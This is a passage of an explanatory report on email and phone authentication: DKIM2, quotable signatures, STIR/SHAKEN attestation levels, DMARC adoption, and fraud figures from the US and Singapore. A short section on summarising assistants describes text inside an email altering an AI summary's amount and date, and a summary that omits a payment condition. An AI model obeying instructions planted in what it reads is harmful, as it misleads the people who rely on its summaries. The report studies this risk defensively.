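| Envelope sender | manager@buyer.example | bounces@lists.example |
| Envelope recipient | project@lists.example | accounts@supplier.example |
| Signing domain | buyer.example | lists.example |

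The supplier's server can then check the message as follows:

1. It hashes the five lines that arrived and compares the result with the list's hash.
2. It applies the recipe, hashes the remaining four lines and compares the result with the hash from the manager's company.
3. It fetches both public keys from the DNS and tests both signatures.
4. It checks that the two journeys join up. The company sent the message to an address at lists.example, and the next sender was also at lists.example. The last pair of addresses must match those used in the actual delivery.
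5. It checks that the domain in the From field matches the domain that signed when that field was written.

If everything matches, the supplier's server has verified that buyer.example signed these four lines and that the list added only the footer. With ARC, the server would have had to trust the list about the original message.

Step 4 checks what Clayton and colleagues call the chain of custody. They designed it largely to counter replay, in which a criminal gets a provider to sign one message and then resends it to thousands of people with the signature intact. DKIM2 requires forwarders to sign too and mailing lists to flag that they sent out several copies, so large numbers of unexplained copies are easier to notice.

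Step 5 requires every From field the message has had to be "Authentic". If the list puts its own address there, it has to sign with its own domain and include a recipe that restores the manager's address. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), a companion draft, recommends that forwarders keep replacing From addresses whose domains have a DMARC policy, so readers would still see the list's address for some time, but software could recover the manager's. A From field with more than one address can never be authentic, which rules out De Ceukelaire's trick with two From addresses. As in DMARC, though, the comparison ignores the part of the address before the @ sign.

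### What a DKIM2 pass leaves open

If the list deleted line 3, in which the manager asks for the payment to wait, and supplied a correct recipe for restoring it, the message would pass. Clayton and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't show whether the declared changes "are or are not benign". The supplier's server could recover the missing line, but the draft doesn't require mail programs to show readers what an intermediary removed.

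Herr advises receivers to keep judging each reviser's reputation, because a dishonest reviser can construct a consistent but misleading history for a message it wrote itself. Such a reviser still couldn't produce a valid first signature for buyer.example without that company's key, so it can lie about much less than it could under ARC.

The design is still changing. Herr's September draft describes a flag that would let a sender ask intermediaries not to modify a message, but Clayton and colleagues had removed it by November. In August, *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (Moccia, 2026) proposed dividing DKIM2 into two profiles to help adoption. It is also undecided whether DMARC will accept a DKIM2 signature as one of its checks. Herr expects old and new signatures to coexist for some time and recommends that senders use both.

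### Changes that nobody can undo

Some intermediaries remove text to stop it from travelling further. Herr's examples are a security system that deletes credit card numbers from outgoing mail and a gateway that strips infected attachments. A full recipe would put the deleted card number back into the message, in a header that every later server could read.

DKIM2 has a null recipe, `{"b": null}`, which a reviser uses to declare that the receiver can't rebuild the previous body. The null recipe isn't available for header fields, so the reviser always has to make the previous From address recoverable. Herr recommends the null recipe for sensitive material and asks receivers not to penalize a known security service for using it.

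If an intermediary's change is irreversible, the receiver can no longer compare the earlier text with its hash. The check ends in a permanent error, and the message doesn't count as fully verified. A company may accept it anyway, for example because it hired the gateway that made the change. But the company has no such contract with the next recipient, and the draft forbids forwarding the message without a special arrangement. DKIM2 therefore still depends on trusting the intermediary for such changes, but it is meant to limit that trust to parties who have agreed to it.

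An intermediary can also discard all the earlier DKIM2 records and start a new chain as the message's originator. The message can then pass only if the From address is in a domain the intermediary can sign for.

### Could an assistant write a recipe?

Suppose the list's server ran an assistant that replaced the manager's four lines with one: "The manager has approved the €18,000 payment." A recipe would have no original lines to copy. Nobody could work out the original from the summary either, because many different messages could have led to it, including one that didn't ask anybody to wait.

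The assistant could get around this by putting all four original lines into the recipe as data. DKIM2 would allow it, and the signature on the original would verify. But the assistant would then be sending the original along with the summary. The signature would prove what the manager's company sent, and the receiver would still have no test of whether the summary was faithful to it. This summary isn't, because it omits the manager's condition.

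With a null recipe, the summary would produce a permanent error. Starting a new chain seems most accurate, because the company running the assistant would then appear as the originator of the words it produced. This agrees with Crocker's view that a digest is a new message. The summary could then pass every check as that company's message and still be wrong about the manager.

The clerk's own assistant has an advantage over a mailing list because it works after delivery. The supplier's email is still in her mailbox, and her company's server has already checked its signature, so nobody has to reconstruct the original. If the assistant quotes the email exactly, ordinary software can look for the quoted words in the stored copy, but it can't check a paraphrase this way.

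This only helps with messages she has, and she doesn't have the original of the manager's supposed reply. To check the pasted version without asking her manager, she would need a signature that was still valid after someone had cut the message down to a quotation.

### Signatures that survive cutting

Cryptographers have designed signatures that remain valid after certain changes to a message. *Modification tolerant signature schemes (2022)* describes the basic case of redactable signatures, in which someone passes on only extracts of a signed document and the recipient can still verify who signed it. The person who cuts the document doesn't need the signer's key or help. *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment (2022)* gives the example of a government that must remove private information before releasing a signed document to a citizen. With an ordinary signature, the original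 signer would have to sign the shortened version again. Related "sanitizable" signatures let a chosen party rewrite certain passages.

Redactable signatures usually have to keep the removed text secret. In *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*, Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022) dropped this requirement and built a simpler scheme for quotations. They envisioned a newspaper signing an article, a reader sharing a few sentences on social media, and other people verifying where the words came from.

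The scheme uses a hash tree. For the manager's message, let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the four sentences, let H be the hash function and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. Her company's server first hashes each sentence, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

- *h*₁ = H(00 ‖ *s*₁), and likewise *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ for the other sentences
- *a* = H(01 ‖ *h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)
- *b* = H(01 ‖ *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
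- root = H(01 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*)

The server signs only the root. Suppose the supplier quotes the second sentence, "I approve the payment." Its mail program attaches *h*₁, *b* and the signature. The clerk's program hashes the quoted sentence to get *h*₂, combines that with *h*₁ to get *a*, and combines *a* with *b* to get the root. It then checks the signature on the root with her own company's public key. If the supplier had changed one word, the program would have computed a different root and the check would have failed.

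The proof stays small for long texts. Quoting one sentence from a document of 1,024 sentences requires ten hashes, and signing the whole document takes only one slow public-key operation. The prefixes 00 and 01 mark whether a value came from a sentence or from a pair of hashes. Without them, a forger could present *h*₃ ‖ *h*₄ as a sentence and still reach the right root. Boyar and colleagues prove that with this precaution nobody can feasibly forge a quotation if the hash function and the underlying signature are secure.

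The tree also reveals omissions. Suppose the supplier quotes sentences 1, 2 and 4: "I have seen the invoice for €18,000. I approve the payment. I am back on Monday." The quote reads smoothly and each sentence is genuine, but the proof shows that sentence 3 is missing. The clerk's program could mark the gap, which would give her a good reason to ask her manager what was left out. A redactable signature with full privacy would hide the gap.

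But the scheme protects secrets poorly. Anyone who receives *h*₁ can work out the first sentence by hashing versions with different invoice amounts until one matches. This matters little for a published article but could matter a lot for private email.

To use quotable signatures in email, the sender's server would have to sign messages this way, the quoting program would have to copy the proof along with the words, and the reader's program would have to check it. DKIM and DKIM2 don't provide for this, since each computes a single hash of the whole body. Even with quotable signatures, a verified quotation would identify only the manager's company, unless she had her own key. The signatures also wouldn't verify a summary such as "Your manager approved the €18,000 payment", which combines two of her sentences and matches neither.

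### Where the comparison with mailing lists fails

A mailing list makes small changes that are much the same for every message. Its software can identify exactly what it added, so it can write an accurate recipe. The author of a message can't normally make the list move the footer or delete another person's sentence.

A summariser may change every word of a message, and what it writes depends on what the message contains. In Gibney's experiments, text inside an email could replace the real amount and date in the summary. A developer could have the summariser list the passages it relied on, but an email that distorts the summary might also distort the list.

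This also limits how much an assistant's provider could achieve with ARC's remedy of approving certain intermediaries. Approving a mailing list makes sense because an honest operator will probably treat tomorrow's messages as it treated today's. But an honest company's summariser can still deliver an attacker's sentence, because whoever writes the email has some control over the summary. If the company signed all its summaries, the clerk would know which assistant had produced each one, but the signature would be just as valid on a summary that the supplier had manipulated.

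## What does a verified phone call prove, and how many calls are verified?

The clerk can settle most doubts about the approval by phoning her manager on a number she already has. An incoming call is less reliable, even if it shows her manager's number and a familiar voice tells her to pay the €18,000. Callers can display someone else's number, much as email senders can put someone else's address in the From field. Since 2021 the United States has required many phone carriers to sign calls so that the recipient's carrier can check the number.

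### Why callers can choose the number shown

A phone call carries two numbers. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a policy statement from the UK's communications regulator, calls them the Network Number, which carriers use to identify where the call came from, and the Presentation Number, which the recipient sees. They are usually the same, but modern phone systems let callers change the Presentation Number.

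The number a caller displays can differ from the number they call from for good reasons, as MailFrom and From can in email. A call centre may call for several companies, and a company with many lines may want customers to call back on one number. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but displays the office number. US law therefore bans misleading caller ID only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A carrier can't see intent, so it can't apply this law by rejecting every call whose two numbers differ.

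### One call, from signature to check

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for signing calls. The IETF developed the STIR part, which defines a signed token, and the phone industry added SHAKEN, which standardises how carriers use it. The American system is the largest, so suppose the clerk and her manager work in the United States. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, describes most of the following steps:

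1. The manager dials the clerk. The manager's carrier considers what it knows about its customer and the number, and chooses an attestation level: A, B or C.
2. The carrier creates a token containing the manager's number, the clerk's number, the time and the level, and signs it with a secret key.
3. It puts the token in the "Identity header" of the message that sets up the call, with the location of the matching public key.
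4. Any carriers in between pass the header on.
5. The clerk's carrier fetches the public key, tests the signature and compares the token with the call. It can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The token includes the clerk's number and the time, so a criminal can't usefully copy it onto thousands of other calls. DKIM2 is meant to make this kind of replay harder in email.

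Any domain owner can set up DKIM, but a US carrier needs a certificate to sign calls. To get one, it must meet the conditions set by STI-GA, the industry-run governance authority for call signing. STI-GA's policies also allow for revoking a carrier's access. ARC never had a comparable way to decide whose signatures should count.

The manager's company doesn't sign the call, however. Its carrier does, and the signature is the carrier's word about a customer.

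### Levels A, B and C

The attestation level indicates how much the carrier knows about the caller's right to the number.

| Level | What the carrier vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, "full" | It put the call on the internet-based network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | The manager calls from her desk, on a number that this carrier assigned to her company |
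| B, "partial" | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | Her company makes its outgoing calls through a second carrier but still displays the number it got from the first |
| C, "gateway" | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | The supplier calls from abroad, and a US carrier brings the call into the country |

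All three callers in the table are honest. The lower levels mean that the carrier can't rule out spoofing, the industry's word for showing a number that isn't the caller's. The FCC stresses that calls at these levels aren't necessarily spoofed.

The "customer" may also be a company that resells phone service. In that case the carrier may be able to identify the reseller without knowing who is calling.

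### What level A leaves open

A correct level A attestation establishes that the carrier's customer may use the number, but not who is speaking. The carrier would sign the call the same way if a colleague picked up the manager's desk phone or a thief used her mobile, and it doesn't check whether the voice is hers.

Level A also doesn't show that the caller is honest. Ofcom says some scammers obtain real UK numbers, use them briefly and discard them. Someone who did the same with a US number could correctly receive an A for every call, just as the owner of a lookalike domain can pass DMARC.

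Level A can also be wrong, because each carrier grades its own customers. The technical standard lets each carrier set its own policy on what counts as a legitimate right to a number. In 2024 the FCC found that a carrier called Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) that displayed a false number and played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had simply accepted its customer's assurance that it was entitled to use the numbers.

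### The rollout in the United States

The TRACED Act, signed on 30 December 2019, required the FCC to make carriers adopt STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. For older equipment, it required only "reasonable measures".

The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer two more years to implement STIR/SHAKEN. It then found that small carriers without their own network facilities were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls, and cut their extension to one year. It gave older networks an extension with no end date. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists only two remaining extensions for hardship: one for small carriers whose customers call by satellite, and one for carriers that can't get the credentials to sign calls. Only 105 carriers, about 1% of those that filed,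 claimed to need the second extension, and many didn't fully explain why.

The FCC extended the call-signing requirement to carriers that bring in foreign calls, and then to the first intermediate carrier that handles an unsigned call.

Some carriers had been paying other companies to sign their calls with those companies' certificates, so a signature could identify a company that had no dealings with the caller. Since 18 September 2025, FCC rules have required a carrier to choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate, though it can still hire someone to do the technical work (FCC, 2025). As a result, STI-GA approved more than 550 new carriers in 2025, up from just over 100 in 2024. Most of the 2025 approvals came between June and September.

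In April 2025 the FCC proposed rules for the older networks that strip signatures. In May 2026 it proposed writing the three levels into its own rules and specifying the evidence a carrier needs for an A. Acceptable evidence would include the carrier having assigned the number to the customer, or a delegate certificate, with which the number's provider passes on the right to use it. The company that deals directly with the caller would have to choose the level, even if it was only a reseller, and carriers would have to investigate the companies that send them calls. According to TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026), the FCC also proposed ending the two remaining hardship exemptions.

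The FCC seems unsure how far clearer rules will help. It calls vague criteria the "primary cause" of wrong attestation levels in one paragraph and dishonest carriers the "main driver" in the next. If dishonest carriers are the main problem, clearer criteria will mostly make those carriers easier to punish. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), published in July, still refers to the May measures as proposals, so they were not in force then.

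### How one old link removes the signature

The token travels in the header of an internet message. Older phone networks set up calls with a different signalling system that has no place for that header, so when a call enters one of these networks, the equipment passes on the caller's number and drops the token. If the next carrier converts the call back to internet form, that carrier has the number without the token that verifies it.

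Suppose the manager's carrier signs her call at level A and an intermediate carrier sends it over one old link. Every carrier after that link receives an unsigned call, even if its own equipment is modern. None of them can recreate the token, because only the first carrier has the key and knows the manager's company. A later carrier could sign the call itself, but only at level C.

An honest caller loses her proof because of someone else's equipment, as an email sender does when a mailing list's footer breaks a DKIM signature. The phone case is worse in one respect, because an email with a broken signature still shows that some server signed it, while the clerk's carrier can't tell whether a call lost its token or never had one.

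According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), stripped signatures can lead carriers to block legitimate calls or label them as spam. The FCC considers the best solution to be converting every network to internet technology. In the meantime, it proposed assessing ways to authenticate calls on older networks and possibly requiring one. Since 2020, its rules have let carriers with old equipment comply by taking part in efforts to develop such a method, so they face little pressure to replace the equipment.

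A dishonest carrier may even want the signature to disappear. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), TransNexus, which sells software for signing and screening calls, wondered whether some companies sign calls as required and then deliberately route them over old links "to launder their identity". It didn't name any companies.

### How many calls arrive signed

More than 1,900 carriers were taking part in call signing by the end of 2025, according to STI-GA. The FCC's database of carriers had over 11,000 filings in July 2026, but many were from companies, such as resellers, that may be exempt because they don't control the equipment needed for signing. Neither number measures the proportion of calls that arrive signed, because one large carrier can handle more calls than hundreds of small ones. STI-GA reports that this proportion is still rising but gives no figure.

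Estimates of that proportion come from companies that sell call analytics. Even the FCC relied on TransNexus when it wrote in 2025 that as many as 57.2% of calls may lose their signatures on the way. TransNexus had measured how many calls arrived without a signature, and some of those were probably never signed.

In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls arrived signed, up from 42.8% in the early 2025 figures that the FCC used. This was the highest rate TransNexus had recorded since it began publishing monthly figures in 2021. Its data cover calls that hundreds of its customers received from other carriers. The shares TransNexus gives for levels A, B and C add up to 47.5%, and it doesn't explain why this is lower than 54.8%.

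Another analytics firm, TNS (2026), found that 85% of calls between the seven largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers. A national average therefore depends heavily on which carriers' calls the firm can see. If the clerk and her manager both use large carriers, the manager's calls will probably arrive signed, but a small supplier's calls may well not.

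Canada has also made call signing compulsory, and its regulator, the CRTC, collected reports from carriers for several years. The CRTC's *Reduction of reporting requirements for STIR/SHAKEN* (2025) concludes that carriers authenticate the "vast majority" of their internet-based calls. It gives no percentage, and its conclusion leaves out calls on older networks, so we can't compare it with the American figures.

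### Unwanted calls with valid signatures

TransNexus also estimates how many of the calls at each level are robocalls. In August 2026 the overall figure was 3.2%.

| Level | Share of all arriving calls | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

These figures suggest that the level helps indicate whether a call is a robocall. A call at level A was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, and a call at level C was more than twice as likely. But the level is a poor guide to calls from the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls, because those carriers gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed.

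The FCC quotes a claim by Numeracle, which sells identity checks for business callers, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The TransNexus figures imply that only about one in six robocalls did. The two firms counted different things, since some robocalls are lawful, such as medical appointment reminders, and some illegal calls come from live people. Even if Numeracle is right, the clerk needs to know what share of calls with an A are illegal. That share is probably far smaller than 48% because most calls are legitimate.

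Calls that display invalid numbers are clearer evidence of wrong attestation levels, because no customer can have the right to use such a number. According to TNS data cited by the FCC, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls in the first half of 2025, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or B. That result is harder to interpret, because a carrier that assigns a B hasn't vouched for the number.

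Most of these percentages come from companies with something to sell or from the industries that scammers impersonate. The official evidence is mainly individual findings, such as the Lingo case, and STI-GA's 2024 acknowledgement that many calls had the wrong attestation level. Together, these sources establish that false A's are a real problem, but not how common they are.

A signature with the wrong level still identifies the carrier that signed the call, which STI-GA says makes illegal calls faster to trace. Tracing could achieve a lot if few carriers are responsible, and one company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. But somebody has to act on the results. STI-GA's report on 2025 mentions 99 carriers that lost their credentials over unpaid fees, 99 over missing financial data and seven over deleted database filings, but none that lost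 them for giving calls the wrong level.

### The UK's alternative

In February 2024 the UK regulator, Ofcom, decided not to proceed with call signing "at this time", partly because foreign carriers don't have to follow British rules, so calls from abroad with foreign numbers would rarely be fully verified. Commsrisk, a trade site, quotes two further reasons: signing would be complex, costly and slow to introduce, and it wouldn't by itself stop callers abroad from displaying false UK mobile numbers.

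Ofcom chose to focus on calls that show an implausible number for their route. Since January 2025, carriers have had to block most calls that arrive from abroad showing a UK landline number. They also block calls from numbers on a "Do Not Originate" list, which banks and public bodies use only for incoming calls. UK carriers can make both checks without the foreign carrier's cooperation.

Calls from abroad that show UK mobile numbers are harder to block, because British people take their phones abroad. Ofcom therefore exempted these calls from blocking, and some carriers suspect that scammers switched to mobile numbers once landline numbers stopped working for them. In early 2026, Ofcom asked the UK's mobile networks for data on these calls. The networks had received about six times as many as they knew to be genuine. Some of the others may have come from legitimate internet-based services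 that use mobile numbers, so the data don't show how many calls had false numbers.

On 15 July 2026 Ofcom announced how it would close the gap. From 15 July 2027, the first UK carrier to handle such a call should withhold the number unless the call arrived by a route that verifies it. Calls that travellers make over 4G or 5G usually pass through their home network, which checks the number, but calls over older mobile networks may not. In Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia, the carrier instead checks with the caller's home network in real time whether that customer is abroad. Ofcom thought this would be difficult in the UK, which has no agreed system for such queries.

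If the clerk worked in London and a criminal overseas called her using her manager's mobile number, her phone would show no number. The same would happen if her manager was abroad and the manager's call came in over an old network without a check. The criminal's call would still get through. In Ofcom's survey, 17% of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from a withheld number, compared with 24% for an unfamiliar UK mobile number. A criminal with a real British SIM card would not be affected.

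The British rules are simpler and don't depend on carriers grading their own customers honestly. But they provide no positive evidence about a call that gets through, and no signature that investigators could use to trace it. They also cover only phone calls, and Ofcom dealt with scam texts separately.

### Showing "unknown" as unknown

Level C lets a carrier pass on a call while disclosing that it doesn't know the caller. The recipient's carrier can then treat the call with more caution, and investigators can see where it entered the network. Both benefits depend on keeping the level attached to the signature, because a level C token passes the same cryptographic check as a level A token. If the clerk's phone displayed "verified" for every valid signature, a level C call would look to her as if the carrier had vouched for the caller.

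Even if "verified" appeared only on level A calls, it could mislead the clerk, because it applies to the number and she will probably think it applies to the person. TransNexus' *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers that show recipients a call has level A to show a verified caller name too. The clerk would then at least know whose identity somebody had checked, though the name might be her company's and not her manager's.

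An email assistant could make the same mistake with the supplier's message. If it put "verified" above its summary because the supplier's domain had passed DMARC, the clerk could easily think the check covered her manager's approval. The accurate grade for the quoted reply is "we do not know who wrote this", and it helps her only if it appears beside the approval.

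## What got senders to adopt authentication, and did impersonation fraud fall?

American phone carriers sign calls because the law requires it. Most owners of email domains had no such duty, and for years they could choose whether to publish SPF and DMARC records. The clerk's mail server can check the supplier's email against these records only if the supplier has published them.

### How many domains publish records

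Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, looked up the records of 12.8 million domains taken from a ranking of popular websites between January and May 2023. They also compared the top million with earlier surveys of the same size.

| Survey | Domains with SPF | Domains with DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Top million, 2014 | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| Top million, 2022 | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| Top million, 2023 | 60.2% | 22.6% |
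| All 12.8 million, 2023 | 56.5% | 13.6% |

The DMARC column counts any record, including one whose policy is "none", so the share of domains whose owners asked receivers to reject forgeries was probably well below these figures. The jump from 2022 to 2023 may partly reflect the two surveys' use of different rankings. Many websites don't handle email. Of the domains in the top million that had a server for incoming mail, 79.3% had an SPF record.

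Czybik and colleagues found errors in the SPF records of 211,018 domains, or 2.9% of those with a record. Some were typing mistakes, such as "ipv4" where the standard has "ip4". Others came from bad advice. The web host Bluehost recommended a record that makes the receiving server do 14 DNS lookups, although the standard allows only ten.

Lax records were far more common than broken ones. About a third of the domains with SPF authorised fewer than 20 network addresses, but 34.7% authorised more than 100,000. Fifty-four domains authorised essentially the whole internet, 15 of them apparently because someone had misunderstood the notation. Most of the large totals came from the "include" instruction, which lets an owner adopt a mail provider's entire list of servers. The owner then depends on the provider to stop its other customers from sending mail from the owner's domain.

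### Who pays and who benefits

A supplier may need months to prepare for a strict DMARC policy, but much of the benefit goes to others, such as the clerk's company, which receives fewer forged invoices. If the supplier makes a mistake, its genuine invoices end up in quarantine and its customers pay late. A policy of "none" avoids that risk but leaves recipients to deal with most of the forgeries.

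The choice is easier for a domain that sends no mail, because its owner can publish a one-line record forbidding all mail from it without losing any legitimate messages. More than 200,000 domains in the survey had such a record.

In May 2023, Czybik and colleagues also sent domain owners 111,951 emails explaining their errors and how to fix them. About 300 people thanked the researchers and three complained. Two weeks later, 6,931 errors, or 3.3% of the total, were gone.

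Even that small improvement may have had little to do with the emails. The researchers didn't write to anyone about one type of error, in which a record refers to another record that the server can't find. Going by their figures, these errors fell by 2.9% over the same two weeks, compared with 3.6% for the types they did write about. Two weeks is a short time, though, and many of the emails went to general addresses such as postmaster@, which people may not check regularly.

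Some organisations could require authentication rather than just recommend it. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security directed federal civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and gave them a year to reach a "reject" policy. From February 2024 Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC record. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail services in May 2025. A company that ignored the mailbox providers' rules risked having its newsletters and receipts refused or filed as spam, which gave it a reason of its own to adopt authentication.

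Unlike the federal agencies, which had to reach "reject", senders could satisfy the mailbox providers' rules with a policy of "none". The providers' rules could therefore add many DMARC records without adding many requests to reject forgeries. They also didn't cover small senders, so a supplier that sends forty emails a day could still go without DMARC. Czybik and colleagues collected their data before any of the mailbox providers' rules took effect, so their adoption figures are probably too low for 2026 and don't measure the effect of those rules.

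### Losses in the United States

If authentication had made impersonation much harder, we might expect losses to fall. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. One of its categories is business email compromise, in which criminals get a person or company to transfer money, typically by breaking into email accounts or imitating someone the victim trusts.

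| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise: complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise: losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Phishing and spoofing: complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |

Losses from business email compromise were slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023, the year before the Google and Yahoo rules. The 2025 losses averaged about $123,000 per complaint. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by more than a third in 2024, when the rules took effect. But that category also covers texts and phone calls, and the FBI files each complaint under only one type of crime, so a phishing email that leads someone into a fraudulent investment may be counted as investment fraud.

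The figures for business email compromise have a similar problem, because they combine frauds that DMARC could stop with frauds that it couldn't. The FBI describes a house buyer in Missouri who received payment instructions for more than $1.3 million in a "compromised email" from what appeared to be the title company. If the criminals had broken into the company's real account, the message would have passed every authentication check. In another case, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email impersonated their attorneys. DMARC might have prevented that fraud, but only if the email used the attorneys' exact domain, and the FBI doesn't give the address. The category also includes fraud through phone numbers and virtual meetings.

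The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Between 2024 and 2025, reported losses to criminals posing as businesses rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion, and losses to criminals posing as government agencies rose from $789 million to about $920 million.

The figures by contact method cover all kinds of fraud. According to the FTC, email was the most common way scammers reached people in 2023 and 2024. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that text messages took first place in 2025. A few busy text campaigns can change the order, so this shift is not good evidence that email security improved. The FTC partly attributes a 40% rise in reports of government impostors to messages about unpaid road tolls.

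Social media accounted for the largest losses. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares losses in 2025 with those in 2020. Quartz (2026) puts the 2025 losses at more than $2.1 billion and notes that losses on Facebook alone exceeded those from texts and emails combined. Because social media losses are so large, even a large fall in forged email could go unnoticed in total fraud figures.

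Complaint data are also incomplete. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official says reported losses are a fraction of the real ones because many victims never complain. The official also links part of the recent rise to more reports of losses above $100,000, so the money lost can grow much faster than the number of people cheated. Victims who do complain often don't know whether a criminal forged an address, registered a similar one or broke into a real account. Nobody files a complaint about a forgery that a mail server rejected, though such rejections would make up most of DMARC's success.

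### A stranger's text in the bank's thread

Singapore's experience with text messages is easier to interpret because the authorities introduced a rule against one type of forgery and then published figures on it.

A company that sends texts can display a name, called a sender ID, instead of a phone number. In December 2021, criminals sent texts under the name "OCBC", one of Singapore's largest banks, and claimed there was a problem with the recipient's account or card. The texts linked to a copy of the bank's website that asked for passwords and one-time PINs.

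OCBC Bank (2021) explained that phones could not distinguish its texts from forged ones, so they showed both in the same thread. A customer who scrolled up to check whether the sender was genuine would have found real messages from the bank.

Between 8 and 17 December, 26 customers reported losing about S$140,000. The police published a warning on 17 December, but OCBC Bank (2022) eventually counted 790 victims and losses of S$13.7 million, about 80% of which occurred between 23 and 30 December. The victims had entered their own login details on the fake site, but the bank repaid all of them as a gesture of goodwill, partly because its customer service had fallen short. According to Finextra's *OCBC capital limits raised over flawed response to SMS phishing scams*, the country's financial regulator required the bank to hold about S$330 million in additional capital.

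### From a voluntary registry to a compulsory one

Singapore already had a pilot registry of sender IDs when the scam began. The Ministry of Communications and Information told parliament that under the pilot, people still received forged texts until the sender ID's owner confirmed they were fake (MCI, 2022). A new registry, which could block forgeries immediately, opened on 4 March 2022.

Much as with DMARC, membership of the new registry grew quickly only once staying out had consequences. The registry had 25 members at the end of March 2022 and 198 in October, when the government announced that registration would become compulsory. *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023), from IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, gives a total of more than 1,200 in January 2023. A later IMDA summary gives nearly 4,000 by December of that year.

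Since 31 January 2023, texts from unregistered sender names have carried the label "Likely-SCAM". SGNIC, which runs the registry, planned to block these texts after a six-month transition, as the title of its *Sender IDs not registered with the SSIR will be blocked* (2023) indicates. But IMDA's later summary still describes them as labelled.

Unlike DMARC, this rule also covers lookalike names. If a criminal sends texts as "0CBC", with a zero instead of the letter O, they get the scam label unless the registry has accepted that name too. The registry doesn't stop anyone from texting from an ordinary phone number, but those texts don't appear in the bank's thread.

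### Did it work?

IMDA reports that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. This is weak evidence that the registry reduced scams. The starting quarter includes the OCBC scam wave, so some fall was likely anyway. Most organisations had not yet joined the registry, and phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022.

The compulsory rule has better support. IMDA found that cases fell by 70% in the three months after it took effect, and the decline lasted. Texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021, which would be roughly 2,400 cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* lists only 450 cases that began with a text, about 1.2% of the total. Filtering continued throughout, so the registry can't explain the whole decline, but the rule probably contributed to it.

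Total fraud followed a different course:

| Year | Scam cases | Losses (millions of Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | 632.0 |
| 2022 | 31,728 | 660.7 |
| 2023 | 46,563 | 651.8 |
| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,112.4 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 913.1 |

In 2023, the year registration became compulsory, scam cases rose by 47%. Cases in which scammers first contacted victims on social media rose from 7,539 to 13,725, Marketing-Interactive reports. These figures alone don't show that the people who had been forging bank texts moved to Facebook. Many of the newer cases involved fake shops, jobs or investments, which don't depend on copying a bank's sender ID and might have grown anyway.

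The fall in 2025 doesn't show that the registry was working either, because it came two years after the rule and the police connect it with several other measures. They emphasise codes of practice for online platforms, and cases on the services covered fell by 36.5%. In the first half of 2026, cases fell 14.4% from a year earlier to 16,821, and losses fell 17.9% to S$410.6 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026).

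Losses from business email compromise in Singapore fell by 60% in 2025, to S$35.3 million, while the FBI's figure rose by 10%. Domain owners in both countries can use the same email standards, so the standards alone can't explain the difference. The average loss in this type of fraud is also large, so a few big cases could change a small country's total.

### Where the scammers went

More direct evidence of displacement comes from cases where criminals kept using a protected name but switched to a channel the protection didn't cover. The sender ID registry applies only to ordinary texts, but phones show these alongside messages from other systems, such as Apple's iMessage and the newer chat format in Google Messages. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025) says scammers had impersonated registered senders on both services,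 including over 120 cases involving the postal company SingPost.

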